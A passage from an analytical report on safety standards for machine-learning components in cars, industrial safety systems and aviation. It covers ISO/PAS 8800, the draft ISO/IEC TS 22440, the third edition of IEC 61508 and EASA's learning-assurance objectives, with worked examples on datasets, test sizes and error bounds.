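For dataset safety analysis, the paper adapts four established methods of hazard analysis:

| Method | How analysts apply it to a dataset |
|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Go through guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong", and ask what each would mean for the data, such as no pedestrians at night |
| Fault tree analysis | Start from an accident and trace it back to possible gaps in the data |
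| Failure mode and effects analysis | Start from a defect, such as a labelling error, and trace its effects forward |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for unsafe interactions between parts of the system, including the training process |

These methods can reveal a missing kind of scene only if analysts think of it. The paper says the guide-word method depends on expert judgement and warns that STPA produces many scenarios that are hard to rank.

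Its own worked case is less convincing. One requirement calls for at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. The team checks it with test cases derived from equivalence classes. Datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 annotated images pass, while one of 9,000 fails, as does one of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated. These cases only test whether the annotated images are counted correctly. The paper asks reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, but it does not derive the figure.

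A second requirement is that the dataset include annotated examples of partly hidden pedestrians, with no more than 70% of the person hidden. The team tests values just below, at and just above this limit; an example at 69.9% passes and one at 70.1% fails. A dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would also pass. The requirement would improve safety more if it called for a minimum number of mostly hidden pedestrians, since a child stepping out between parked cars is more than 70% hidden at first.

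Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers testing, refers developers to Clause 9 of ISO 26262-6 for deriving test cases. They must use an appropriate combination of its four methods: analysing the requirements, forming equivalence classes, trying boundary values, and guessing likely errors from experience. The Qualcomm team's example of error guessing is a network that mistakes shadows for obstacles. Testers can check for this with simulated scenes or with real images known to cause the error.

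Salay and Czarnecki kept these same four rows in 2018. Equivalence classes are as weak a guide to a network's behaviour here as in TR 5469. Skoglund and colleagues advise adding methods made for learned components. One method analyses the network to search for inputs that cause errors, and another concentrates tests where errors seem most likely. Developers test components separately where they can, then test the integrated system.

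Clause 14 covers operation. Developers plan how to collect data from cars on the road, assess new risks and re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically. The clause also covers guidance for drivers and the prevention of misuse. If developers retrain the model, they must validate and approve it again before it returns to use. This requirement is stricter than the rows on modification in IEC 61508.

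None of the requirements that Hawkins restates varies with the ASIL. The ASIL matters only through ISO 26262, which developers must still follow for random hardware failures and for mistakes in conventional software. Part 6 grades its methods by ASIL, but the requirement that refers to Clause 9 mentions the four methods without their grades, so a developer and an assessor could reasonably disagree about whether the grades apply to a learned component. Annex C tailors Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 for machine learning, but it is informative.

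### Where the numbers come from

Because the measures are not graded, developers have to rely heavily on numerical targets to separate a minor function from a critical one. Clause 8.6 covers quantitative targets and qualitative arguments together, as parts of the assurance argument. A measured error rate can support a claim about performance, but developers also need a qualitative argument that the test data resemble real driving and that the metric reflects the hazard.

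ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the targets, because ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other standards for the whole vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues explain in their paper on hands-off driving that, under ISO 21448, developers first choose a principle for acceptable risk, such as requiring that the system be at least as safe as the one it replaces or that its benefits outweigh any new risks. Developers then break the resulting risk limit down into targets for particular kinds of scenario.

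*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers already have error rates or similar targets for the AI component, derived from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. The older standards provide no way to derive these targets for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. ISO 26262 sets failure rates for random hardware faults, but a network can miss a pedestrian without any hardware fault.

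For the hands-off example, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. By the 3/p rule, a developer would need about 3 million representative kilometres without an event to show this with 95% confidence. If tests show too much risk, Abbaspour and colleagues propose tightening the requirements, for instance by raising the component's confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This would make the car hand back control more often, but it would not help if the component was wrongly 95% confident that the car was on the motorway, which is quite possible on a road that looks like one.

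### From a stop sign to a haze test

Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and co-author of AMLAS, a method for building assurance arguments for machine learning. Hawkins worked through one pass of the life cycle for a component that finds road signs. The component receives a stream of camera images and, for each one, returns a box around every sign and the sign's type. Other parts of the car combine these results over time and decide what to do.

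The starting point is a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which comes from safety analysis of the whole vehicle. Engineers divide it by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. They then consider how many images the car needs for a decision, and how far away it must detect a sign to stop comfortably. The result is three requirements:

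- The component detects stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none in more than 99% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins gives no figure for the permissible number of misses, so a reader cannot check that 95% is enough. Whether it is enough depends on how the missed frames are distributed. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 60 frames at ten frames a second. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the component would practically never miss a sign in all 60. But a component that misses one sign in 20 in every frame, perhaps because the sign is faded, also detects signs in 95% of frames, and a car relying on it would drive past 5% of stop signs.

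At ten frames a second, the false alarm requirement permits up to 360 false frames an hour, so it also relies on other parts of the car to filter them out.

#### One metric for three requirements

Hawkins translates the three requirements into a single metric, mean average precision. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the box an annotator drew, divided by the total area they cover, is high enough. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the component finds. Testers plot precision against recall as they vary the confidence needed to report a sign, and the area under the curve is the average precision. They then average this value over the types of sign. For stop signs, the component must reach at least 0.90 across the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

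Hawkins notes that developers must justify the threshold, which would be hard. Suppose a component detects 90% of stop signs with no false alarms but misses the other 10% at any confidence setting. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes. But if the test images show signs within 80 metres, it fails the original requirement to detect 95% of them. Developers would do better to also test each of the three original requirements separately.

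#### Checking the data

The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. They then check the data against five requirements:

| Requirement | What developers did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | Confirmed that a different camera had comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the camera's position on the car also matches |
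| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed signs that are not used in the UK | Signs found only in the UK are still missing |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the annotators and checked a random sample of labels | How many labels to check, and how many errors to accept |
| Equal numbers of examples for each UK sign | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and removed some speed-limit signs | The component no longer tells the wildlife signs apart |
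| Examples of every viable combination of conditions | Found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images | How closely the synthetic images resemble real ones |

The last requirement is very demanding. The conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If all were viable, the dataset would need 74,304 images to show each of the 43 classes once in every combination, but it has 52,000. Developers made up some of the shortfall with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models to create fog and generative AI to create rain and glare. They checked random samples of the AI-generated images.

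For the model, developers started with a network from a self-driving truck and trained many versions. They kept those that met the requirements on the internal test data and chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. A development log records the reasons for each choice.

#### Testing in haze

People who had not worked on the component assembled a separate verification dataset. They added images at the extremes of each condition, along with combinations that had been difficult for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog was a particular concern because of the car's sensors, so developers added increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images and measured the haze level at which performance fell below the requirement. The chosen model's mean average precision stayed at 0.90 or higher up to a haze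 level of 0.5.

This evidence is useful because it identifies a limit instead of reporting a single average. But the requirement lists fog as none, low, medium or high, and Hawkins does not explain which of these corresponds to 0.5, or how far a driver could see at that level. The test also involves no drivers, although the stated aim was to show that the component spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. Developers also used artificial fog to fill gaps in the training data, so the network may have learned to handle something closer to the test than to real fog. Hawkins suggests that developers could restrict the system to lighter fog if the limit proved too low.

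#### What a different ASIL would have changed

Hawkins's example does not mention an ASIL. A higher ASIL would presumably have led to a stricter limit on missed signs, and so to a figure above 95% and a threshold above 0.90. It would also have brought stricter ISO 26262 requirements for the hardware and the conventional code around the network.

The rules for the learned component itself would have been the same at ASIL A and ASIL D. For both, developers could have checked the same number of labels, accepted the same substitute camera, created the same synthetic rain and stopped the haze test at the same level. An assessor could have asked for more at ASIL D, but would have had to argue for it. AIST's guideline, by contrast, adds specific duties for labels at each level.

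Assurance therefore depends on the numerical targets, which become hard to test when they matter most. By the 3/p rule, testing about 60 different signs without a miss is enough to show that a component misses fewer than 5% of them, but showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 signs.

### A battery gauge under both standards

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a simpler component, which estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery from the voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin.

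The design pairs the network with a conventional monitor, which uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous outputs. The team chose the monitor's tests from the tables in ISO 26262 and the network's tests from an ungraded list of AI-specific methods. Each standard then covers a separate component, as long as the monitor can catch every dangerous error.

To test robustness, the researchers simulated a common hardware fault, in which one bit of a sensor reading is stuck at 0 or 1. They used a network that another group had trained on six discharge cycles, and test data recorded at 25°C. For each of the three inputs, they fixed one bit at a time from the start of a discharge and compared the estimates with those from the original data. With 62 bits per input and two kinds of fault, this made 372 cases.

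Faults in the voltage reading caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings most, but these temperature faults affected the estimates least, so the network's estimates evidently depend less on temperature. The effect also varied during the discharge, with bits stuck at 1 in the voltage reading mattering most below about 44% charge and those in the current reading above about 73%.

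The experiment shows that an engineer cannot predict the network's errors from the size of the input fault alone, which is a good reason to test learned components with fault injection. The experiment does not establish that the design is safe, because the researchers set no limit for an acceptable error and left tests of the monitor for later. Those tests matter because the monitor also needs the voltage, the input whose faults affected the network most. If both read the same faulty sensor, the monitor may fail along with the network.

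### Why the committee set no grades

According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI applications vary widely and have different safety requirements, and the technology changes rapidly, so "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The document therefore concentrates on principles for an assurance argument specific to each project. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, quotes this passage in slides that teach engineers to build such an argument from claims and evidence.

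Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this approach in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. They surveyed research, standards and regulation shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, and called for assurance methods that can accommodate future kinds of AI. They also point out that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new task, changes the model's behaviour and invalidates earlier safety evidence. A technique's grade would be little evidence of what the technique achieved on a particular model.

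In the same survey, Ullrich and colleagues found that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards on data and the whole life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800 has since addressed both without using grades.

The opposite complaint is that developers and assessors have too little specific guidance. In their paper on datasets, Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as "high-level guidance" and offer a method for turning the dataset properties into measurable requirements. CARIAD similarly objects that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how a learned component achieves an ASIL. Each team therefore sets its own minimum. The Qualcomm team requires 10,000 images for training and validation and 2,200 frames for a test set, but another company could choose half or ten times as many. An assessor who thinks a number is too low has no common figure to compare it with.

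The committee's reasons are stronger for training methods than for labels and test sets. A grade for a training method could be out of date within a year or two, but good practice for labels and test sets changes slowly. Whatever model they use, developers can have two people label the same sample of images and measure how often they agree, and they can avoid splitting scenes from one drive between the training and test sets. The committee could have made a few such checks compulsory and left the rest to the safety argument.

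ISO will soon have a chance to reconsider this, because on 10 February 2026 it moved the specification to stage 90.92, which means it will be revised. On 7 October it registered two parts of a successor, this time as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts. Part 2 will contain general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts will add more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning. Any minimum for learned components would most naturally go in those later parts.

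The same working group began two technical reports in June 2026. DIN lists them in the German project register as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. They could give assessors common metrics and examples, but technical reports cannot require anyone to meet a particular value.

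## ISO/IEC TS 22440: the draft requirements for AI in safety functions

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles. Makers of robots, machine guards and process plants work to IEC 61508 or standards derived from it, and their only international document on machine-learning components is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, but as of December 2026 it is still a draft. The draft circulates among committee members, so outsiders know it mainly from scope statements, course outlines and members' remarks.

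### Three parts and where they stand

Plans for a successor to TR 5469 predate its publication. In slides on vehicle safety standards, Simkin (2021) expected the report in spring 2023 and noted that it would continue as a technical specification (TS). The formal proposal for the specification circulated in 2023, before TR 5469 came out in January 2024. According to that proposal, BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the project was needed because companies were starting to use AI in autonomous vehicles and mobile robots, but the general functional safety standards did not fully cover AI, which made it hard for industries to adopt.

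TS 22440 was proposed as a single document containing both requirements and guidance. ISO/IEC deleted that project on 6 May 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024) and on the same day registered Part 1 for requirements, Part 2 for guidance and Part 3 for examples. The split should fix one problem with TR 5469, whose readers often cannot tell whether a sentence recommends something or only mentions it.

The ISO/IEC committee on AI (JTC 1/SC 42) and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 (SC 65A) are writing all three parts through a joint working group. At the national level, BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 went to the British committee on AI, whereas DIN lists the German functional safety committee as responsible for the same part.

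ISO (2026) registered committee drafts of all three parts in February 2026. Comments on the Part 3 draft closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC, 2026). The drafts that ISO registered in July include no later version of any part. In October, the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore (2026) was still teaching from a draft and warned that the content might change. National members still have to vote before ISO and IEC can publish the parts.

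### What is known of the content

The scope covers three uses of AI. The first is AI inside a safety function, such as a network that stops a warehouse truck when people are in its way. The second is AI in a system guarded by a conventional safety function, such as a truck steered by AI that has a bumper switch to stop it. The third is AI used in development, such as a tool that writes or checks the code of an ordinary shutdown program.

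The 2023 scope also included all types of AI, with details on machine learning, and the effects of security threats on safety. The abstract of Part 1 that DIN lists for a project begun in February 2025 omits both points, though the full text may still cover them. According to the abstract, developers should use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. A machine builder would therefore still follow IEC 61508 for the life cycle, the hardware and the conventional code.

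The scope statements of the three parts differ only in their opening words. Each lists the same subjects: terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Readers therefore cannot tell from the scope statements which subjects have binding requirements and which have only advice.

| Subject | What is documented | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Technology classes from TR 5469 | A draft of IEC 61508-1 uses Classes I to III and refers to Part 1 of TS 22440 for details | Whether the tests for each class have changed |
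| Usage levels | A webinar on the draft covered a concept abbreviated AUL, which may mean "AI usage level" | Whether levels A1 to D survive, and what depends on them |
| Three-stage analysis | The October course taught it: acquiring data, inducing knowledge, producing outputs | What developers must show at each stage |
| Properties | The scope includes them | Which ones are compulsory, and how developers must demonstrate them |
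| Techniques | The scope includes them, and the course covered methods of reducing risk | Whether any technique has a grade, by SIL or otherwise |
| Assurance argument | The scope statements and course outlines do not mention one | Whether Part 1 requires one |

The evidence is strongest for the classes, because a second committee has built them into its own draft. The evidence for the usage levels is little more than an abbreviation. The June webinar, which Reynolds & Moore advertised with a voting member of the joint group as speaker, also covered SWTC, AISC and AIP. SWTC fits "software technology class", the term in the IEC 61508-1 draft, but the advertisement does not spell out any of the three abbreviations.

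The evidence on grades is even thinner. The course outline describes the risk reduction methods as ones "to be considered", which sounds more like a list of options than a set of obligations. But this is a trainer's wording, and Part 1 may be stricter. The same outline lists verification and validation "requirements", so the trainers expect binding text at least there.

A post from inside the group suggests a different emphasis. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, sent to a system safety mailing list just before the group met in Sydney in October 2025, Kindermann (2025) noted that some people would prefer light regulation where AI reduces risk by less than SIL 1 requires. He worried about developers who put some data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wanted to ask them about requirements management, configuration management and solid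 proof that the concept is valid, and said the group was heading in this direction.

If the group kept to it, TS 22440 could cover lower risks than IEC 61508, which does not cover a system whose safety functions need less than SIL 1. Japan's guideline already covers such lower risks with its levels 0.1 and 0.2. It is unclear from the post whether the final requirements will vary with the level of risk.

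### What changes when guidance becomes a requirement

ISO and IEC use "shall" only for requirements, "should" for recommendations, and "can" for possibilities. A developer who claims to conform to a technical specification must meet every applicable requirement in it.

TR 5469 advises that the size of a test set should follow from the target failure rate and the confidence required. Suppose the truck's developers test 500 independent scenes with a person in view, and the network detects the person in all of them. By the 3/p rule, this supports a miss rate below about 0.6%. If the safety analysis assumed one miss in 1,000, they needed about 3,000 scenes. An assessor can point this out, but because TR 5469 is a technical report, the developers can reply that the passage is only information. If Part 1 turned the same advice into a "shall", the assessor could record a failure to conform.

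The wording would still matter, because a requirement that developers define a target and test against it would let them choose one miss in 100, for which 300 scenes without a miss are enough. The assessor could confirm that a target existed and that the arithmetic was right, but would have to look to the hazard analysis for a reason to reject the target. ISO/PAS 8800 has the same limitation.

A technical specification is voluntary until a contract, a regulator or another standard requires it. The new edition of IEC 61508 is the most likely to require TS 22440.

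### AI in the third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition is close to publication. Voting on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The list of changes in Part 1 includes a clarification, by software technology class, of how the scope treats AI.

The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows what the clarification amounts to, though the final text may differ:

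| Technology class | The software algorithm | The hardware that runs it |
|---|---|---|
| I: existing standards are enough | IEC 61508 applies | Can have a SIL |
| II: existing standards plus known additional methods | IEC 61508 applies, in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440 | Can have a SIL |
| III: no suitable methods known | Not included in the scope | Can have a SIL |

This is a large change from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, in which people had to interpret a row about fault correction to find out whether they could use a neural network. Under the draft, they would first have to establish the network's class. For Class II, they could then use IEC 61508 if they also met the requirements of TS 22440.

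The boundary between Class II and Class III would therefore become much more important. Under the draft scope, it determines whether the software falls under IEC 61508 at all, rather than only which advice a reader looks up, as in TR 5469. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to argue for Class II. The worked examples in TR 5469 set a poor precedent by putting both networks in Class II on incomplete analyses. Unless Part 1 of TS 22440 has a stricter test, assessors can expect disputes about the boundary.

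The hardware column could mislead buyers. If a chip maker has a processor assessed to SIL 3 and a customer runs a Class III network on it, the SIL covers only the processor and its faults. It gives no assurance that the network will detect a person.

If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is finished, developers of Class II components will need additional requirements that do not yet exist in final form. They could work from a draft, but would risk having to redo part of the assessment. Assessors also need to know how binding the link between the two documents is, which is in some doubt because IEC's summary of changes refers to "external guidance", whereas the draft scope refers to additional requirements.

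Another listed change is a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element achieves. Systematic capability is the degree of confidence, based on the development work, that an element is free enough of systematic failures for a particular SIL. Developers of a learned component would need to support a claim of systematic capability, and how they can do so for a trained network is a matter for TS 22440.

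#### The two rows in Table A.2

What happened to the two rows that TR 5469 described as under review, AI for fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, is not documented. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 3 that national committees voted on between February and May 2025, keeps Annex A as a normative guide to choosing techniques. The graded tables therefore remain, but the draft's list of contents does not show individual rows. None of its annexes from A to H is devoted to AI. The title of Annex G, on systems configured by application data, suggests it might cover machine learning, but its headings concern configuring and programming a system and do not mention training.

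For Part 7, which describes each technique, IEC lists as significant changes a revised annex on software proven in use and the transfer of two other annexes to a new document. The list does not mention AI, but this is only weak evidence that the description of AI is unchanged, because a committee could delete or reword one short description without calling that significant.

The rows could stay as they are without contradicting the new scope, since the one on fault correction does not cover a Class II network that detects people. But to readers who take that row as advice against AI in general, Part 3 would seem to discourage what Part 1 now allows. A sentence of explanation, like the one in the draft amendment for railways, would prevent this. If the committee does not add one, the correction could have to wait until 2028, because the 2025 draft proposes to keep Part 3 stable until then.

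The row on dynamic reconfiguration matters for networks that keep learning in use. TR 5469 already allows these networks only where the AI cannot affect the safety function. If the row stayed unchanged, assessors would have a second reason to object to them at SIL 2 and above.

### Whether to write the rules now

Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, argues for rules by considering what an engineer could say after an accident. He thinks people would now ask why the engineer had risked using AI. One day, the engineer may instead have to explain why they didn't use AI that would have prevented the accident. He says some colleagues believe that day will never come, while others believe it already has, perhaps for applications that are simpler than self-driving cars and have fewer kinds of input.

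The distinction by input is a good one, because rules that demanded thorough coverage of the inputs might be practical for a network like the battery gauge but meaningless for one that processes camera images. The gauge takes three readings, so engineers can try 100 values of each and check all million combinations by computer. (If the network also remembers earlier readings, they have to test sequences too, which is harder.) There are far too many possible camera images to check this way.

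There is also legal and commercial pressure for a standard. KAN, a German occupational safety body, argued in its 2022 article *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that there would be a major need for international standards to support the European Union's AI regulation once it took effect. Reynolds & Moore warns that AI systems face serious hurdles in certification without a safety framework, and cites strong market demand for early information about the draft. The firm has a financial interest, since it charges $3,000 per person for its two-day course, but engineers do need something to show an assessor.

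Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view in the title of their paper on TR 5469, *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*, which they presented in Turin a month after the Sydney meeting. Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469 also supports delay, since he considers it an open question how to verify learned components in safety-critical uses. A committee cannot settle that question by vote, and if it writes requirements anyway, developers may satisfy all of them and still not know how often the network fails.

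Each position is right about different requirements. Keeping a record of the training data, identifying the exact network that was installed and justifying the test set require no new science, and an assessor can check them today. They are close to the management duties on Kindermann's list. A rule that adversarial training is enough for SIL 2, say, would need evidence of how far it reduces dangerous errors, and TR 5469 supplied none. The joint group could publish a useful Part 1 now if it limited the firm requirements to those an assessor can already check, although meeting them would not be enough to justify a SIL for the network.

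Certification bodies are already preparing. The testing company TÜV Rheinland was due to explain what testing bodies would look for, and how developers could close common gaps before formal assessment, in Qt Group's May 2026 webinar *Future-Proofing Physical AI Systems for Certification Readiness* (2026). Companies that are already designing products have reason to follow such advice, so the first assessors' practices may be well established by the time the committee finishes its text.

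## Objectives and prompts in place of techniques: civil aviation and UL 4600

A committee can specify what a developer should be able to show without knowing how much adversarial training reduces risk. Aviation regulators have long written software rules that list objectives, such as showing that tests cover every requirement, and let developers choose the techniques. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, lists topics that a developer's assurance argument has to address. The aviation rules and UL 4600 both use grades, but they don't apply them to techniques.

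### Assurance levels for aircraft and air traffic control

Engineers give each part of an aircraft system a development assurance level (DAL) based on the worst effect its failure could have. DAL A, for failures that could be catastrophic, is the strictest, unlike the car industry's ASILs, where D is the strictest. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, software at DAL A must meet 71 objectives and software at DAL D only 26. At the higher levels, more of the objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work.

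In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, extended this approach to learned components in the second issue of its concept paper on AI. EASA calls the result learning assurance. Its objectives include DM-01 to DM-08 for data management and LM-01 to LM-16 for training and verifying the model. A long table gives each objective one of three grades at each assurance level:

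- The developer should satisfy the objective with independence.
- The developer should satisfy the objective.
- The developer may decide whether to satisfy it.

EASA also grades AI systems by how they work with people. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI works with a person as a team. EASA keeps this scale separate from the assurance level because a system that only assists can still be safety-critical if the pilot relies on it.

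The table has five columns, which line up the aircraft levels with two scales for air traffic systems on the ground, the assurance level (AL) and the software assurance level (SWAL). EASA will not accept learned components in all of them at first:

| Aircraft (DAL) | Ground (AL) | Ground (SWAL) | Where EASA will initially accept a learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Nowhere |
| B | 2 | – | Nowhere |
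| C | 3 | 2 | Aircraft only |
| – | 4 | 3 | Ground only |
| D | 5 | 4 | Both |

EASA sets the limit because it has little experience with the guidance and because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some difficult objectives at the highest levels. The required failure rate would also be hard to demonstrate. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/p rule, showing that would take 3 billion hours of failure-free operation. Japan's guideline also doesn't cover its top levels, and directs developers to redesign the system instead.

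EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of any item inside the learned component, whereas AIST lets developers go down one level if conventional software monitors and corrects the output.

### A data objective: keeping the datasets apart

One of EASA's worked examples is a landing aid that uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway. Under objective DM-06, its developers divide their images into three sets, for training, validation and testing, that are independent enough to meet the data quality requirements they wrote earlier. (This is independence between datasets. Independence in the grades is between people.)

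At higher criticality, EASA expects developers to apply its definition of independence between data sets strictly. At low criticality, they may relax it, for instance by agreeing an acceptable ratio of images that appear in both the training and test sets, though EASA does not suggest a ratio.

Suppose the network misses the runway in 2% of new images but has memorised every image it trained on. If a tenth of the test images are also in the training set, the measured miss rate will be 1.8%, an error that would hardly matter for a minor function. If half of them are, the measured rate will be 1%, which is half the true rate.

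The ratio can also miss a more common problem. If developers scatter successive frames of one landing among the three sets, the ratio can be zero even though the test is misleading. Splitting the data by flight or by airport would avoid this without much extra work, so I see little reason to relax the objective even at DAL D, except where data are very scarce.

DM-07 leaves even more to judgement. Under this objective, developers verify their data, including whether the images cover all the conditions in which the aircraft will use the system. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each condition into steps and count the images in every combination. Five conditions, such as distance, height and visibility, with ten steps each give 100,000 combinations. EASA sets no minimum number of images per combination. It writes that the assessment must be made case by case and in most cases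 "requires extensive expert work and expert judgement".

### A verification objective: how well the network generalises

Under LM-04, developers provide a generalisation bound, a limit they expect the network's error rate on new images to stay under. Under LM-14, they then check this bound using the test set.

EASA's table appears to leave both objectives to the developer's discretion in the two lowest columns, while LM-09, a simpler performance test on the test set, applies in every column. If so, the check on the bound is required for aircraft components at DAL C and optional at DAL D. For ground systems, it would not be required at any level where EASA currently accepts a learned component.

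A developer at DAL C has to decide how to do the check. One standard bound from statistics is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent test images and δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. With 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. Say the developer had anticipated an error rate of at most 3%, and the network gets 2% of the test images wrong. The formula puts the true rate at no more than 3.2%, so the test has not confirmed the bound.

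But that formula holds for any error rate, and is loose when errors are rare. A calculation that accounts for the low rate gives an upper limit of about 2.2% from the same images, which passes comfortably. Both calculations are valid, and the wording of LM-14 allows either. An assessor who knows some statistics should accept the second, but one who had seen only the first in earlier projects might ask the developer to collect more images.

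Both calculations assume that developers drew the test images at random from the real conditions of use, which the data objectives are meant to establish.

After training, developers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and test the converted version on the same test set. EASA draws the process as a W, with one V for training the model and another for installing it. ISO/PAS 8800 has a similar check, but the tables in IEC 61508 have no row for it.

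### What a developer may substitute

EASA follows many of its objectives with "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggestions that a developer may replace with other methods. For DM-07, they include the counting method above and a plot that reduces the data to two or three dimensions so that an engineer can look for empty areas. The developer should still satisfy the objective itself, unless the grade leaves it to the developer's discretion.

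Under IEC 61508, a developer can justify leaving out a highly recommended technique, and any dispute with the assessor is about that omission. In aviation, the dispute is about whether the evidence satisfies the objective. Under LM-09, developers measure performance and record the result, which leaves little to dispute. Under LM-16, they should confirm that their verification of the model is complete, and nearly every part of that claim can be disputed.

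A company that buys data or uses an open-source dataset may treat a later point in the data's history as the origin, provided it explains how the data was managed up to that point. This is a practical answer to a problem that AIST's committee also raised, which is that suppliers of large models keep their training data private. The allowance would be lenient if an assessor accepted an explanation with little detail.

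### Rules still in preparation

The concept paper is guidance, which EASA can apply to an individual project by agreement with the applicant. EASA is also preparing binding rules, and on 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA designed it so that it could later extend to areas of aviation the Act doesn't name.

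The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules; and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

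An industry standard is also missing. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing one together, ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance, as they do DO-178C for conventional software. A company that followed the standard would then meet the new rules.

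SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, describes a standard built on objectives whose number and rigour depend on the effect of a failure. The standard covers only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. The upper limit is DAL C in aircraft, and AL 3 or SWAL 2 on the ground. EASA's 2024 guidance does not yet accept those ground levels, so a supplier of air traffic software at SWAL 2 could follow the whole standard and still be refused, unless EASA relaxes its limit first.

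The slides also state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. Everyone expects such a model to make some mistakes, and the same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, so "correct" presumably means that the error rate is below the threshold. That leaves the hard question of who sets the threshold, as with ISO/PAS 8800.

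Work on the standard has been slow. The joint committee dates from 2019. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, and the document on use cases as due in June 2027. If both documents appear on schedule, companies and assessors will work for six months without the examples that show what sufficient evidence looks like.

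### The American objection

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, involving a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. The company described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could show compliance.

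It was a favorable first case because the network replaces a conventional algorithm that took too much computing, and engineers can presumably run the old algorithm to find the right answer for any input. No algorithm gives the right answer for every picture of a runway. Still, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, reports that researchers have also fitted a runway-sign classifier into the existing assurance process, at up to DAL C. The paper finds the standard methods insufficient above that level.

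The FAA helped to write the draft of ED-324, yet Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it worries about the emphasis on how developers work instead of on the finished model. It would have applicants set requirements for six characteristics and show that the installed model meets them:

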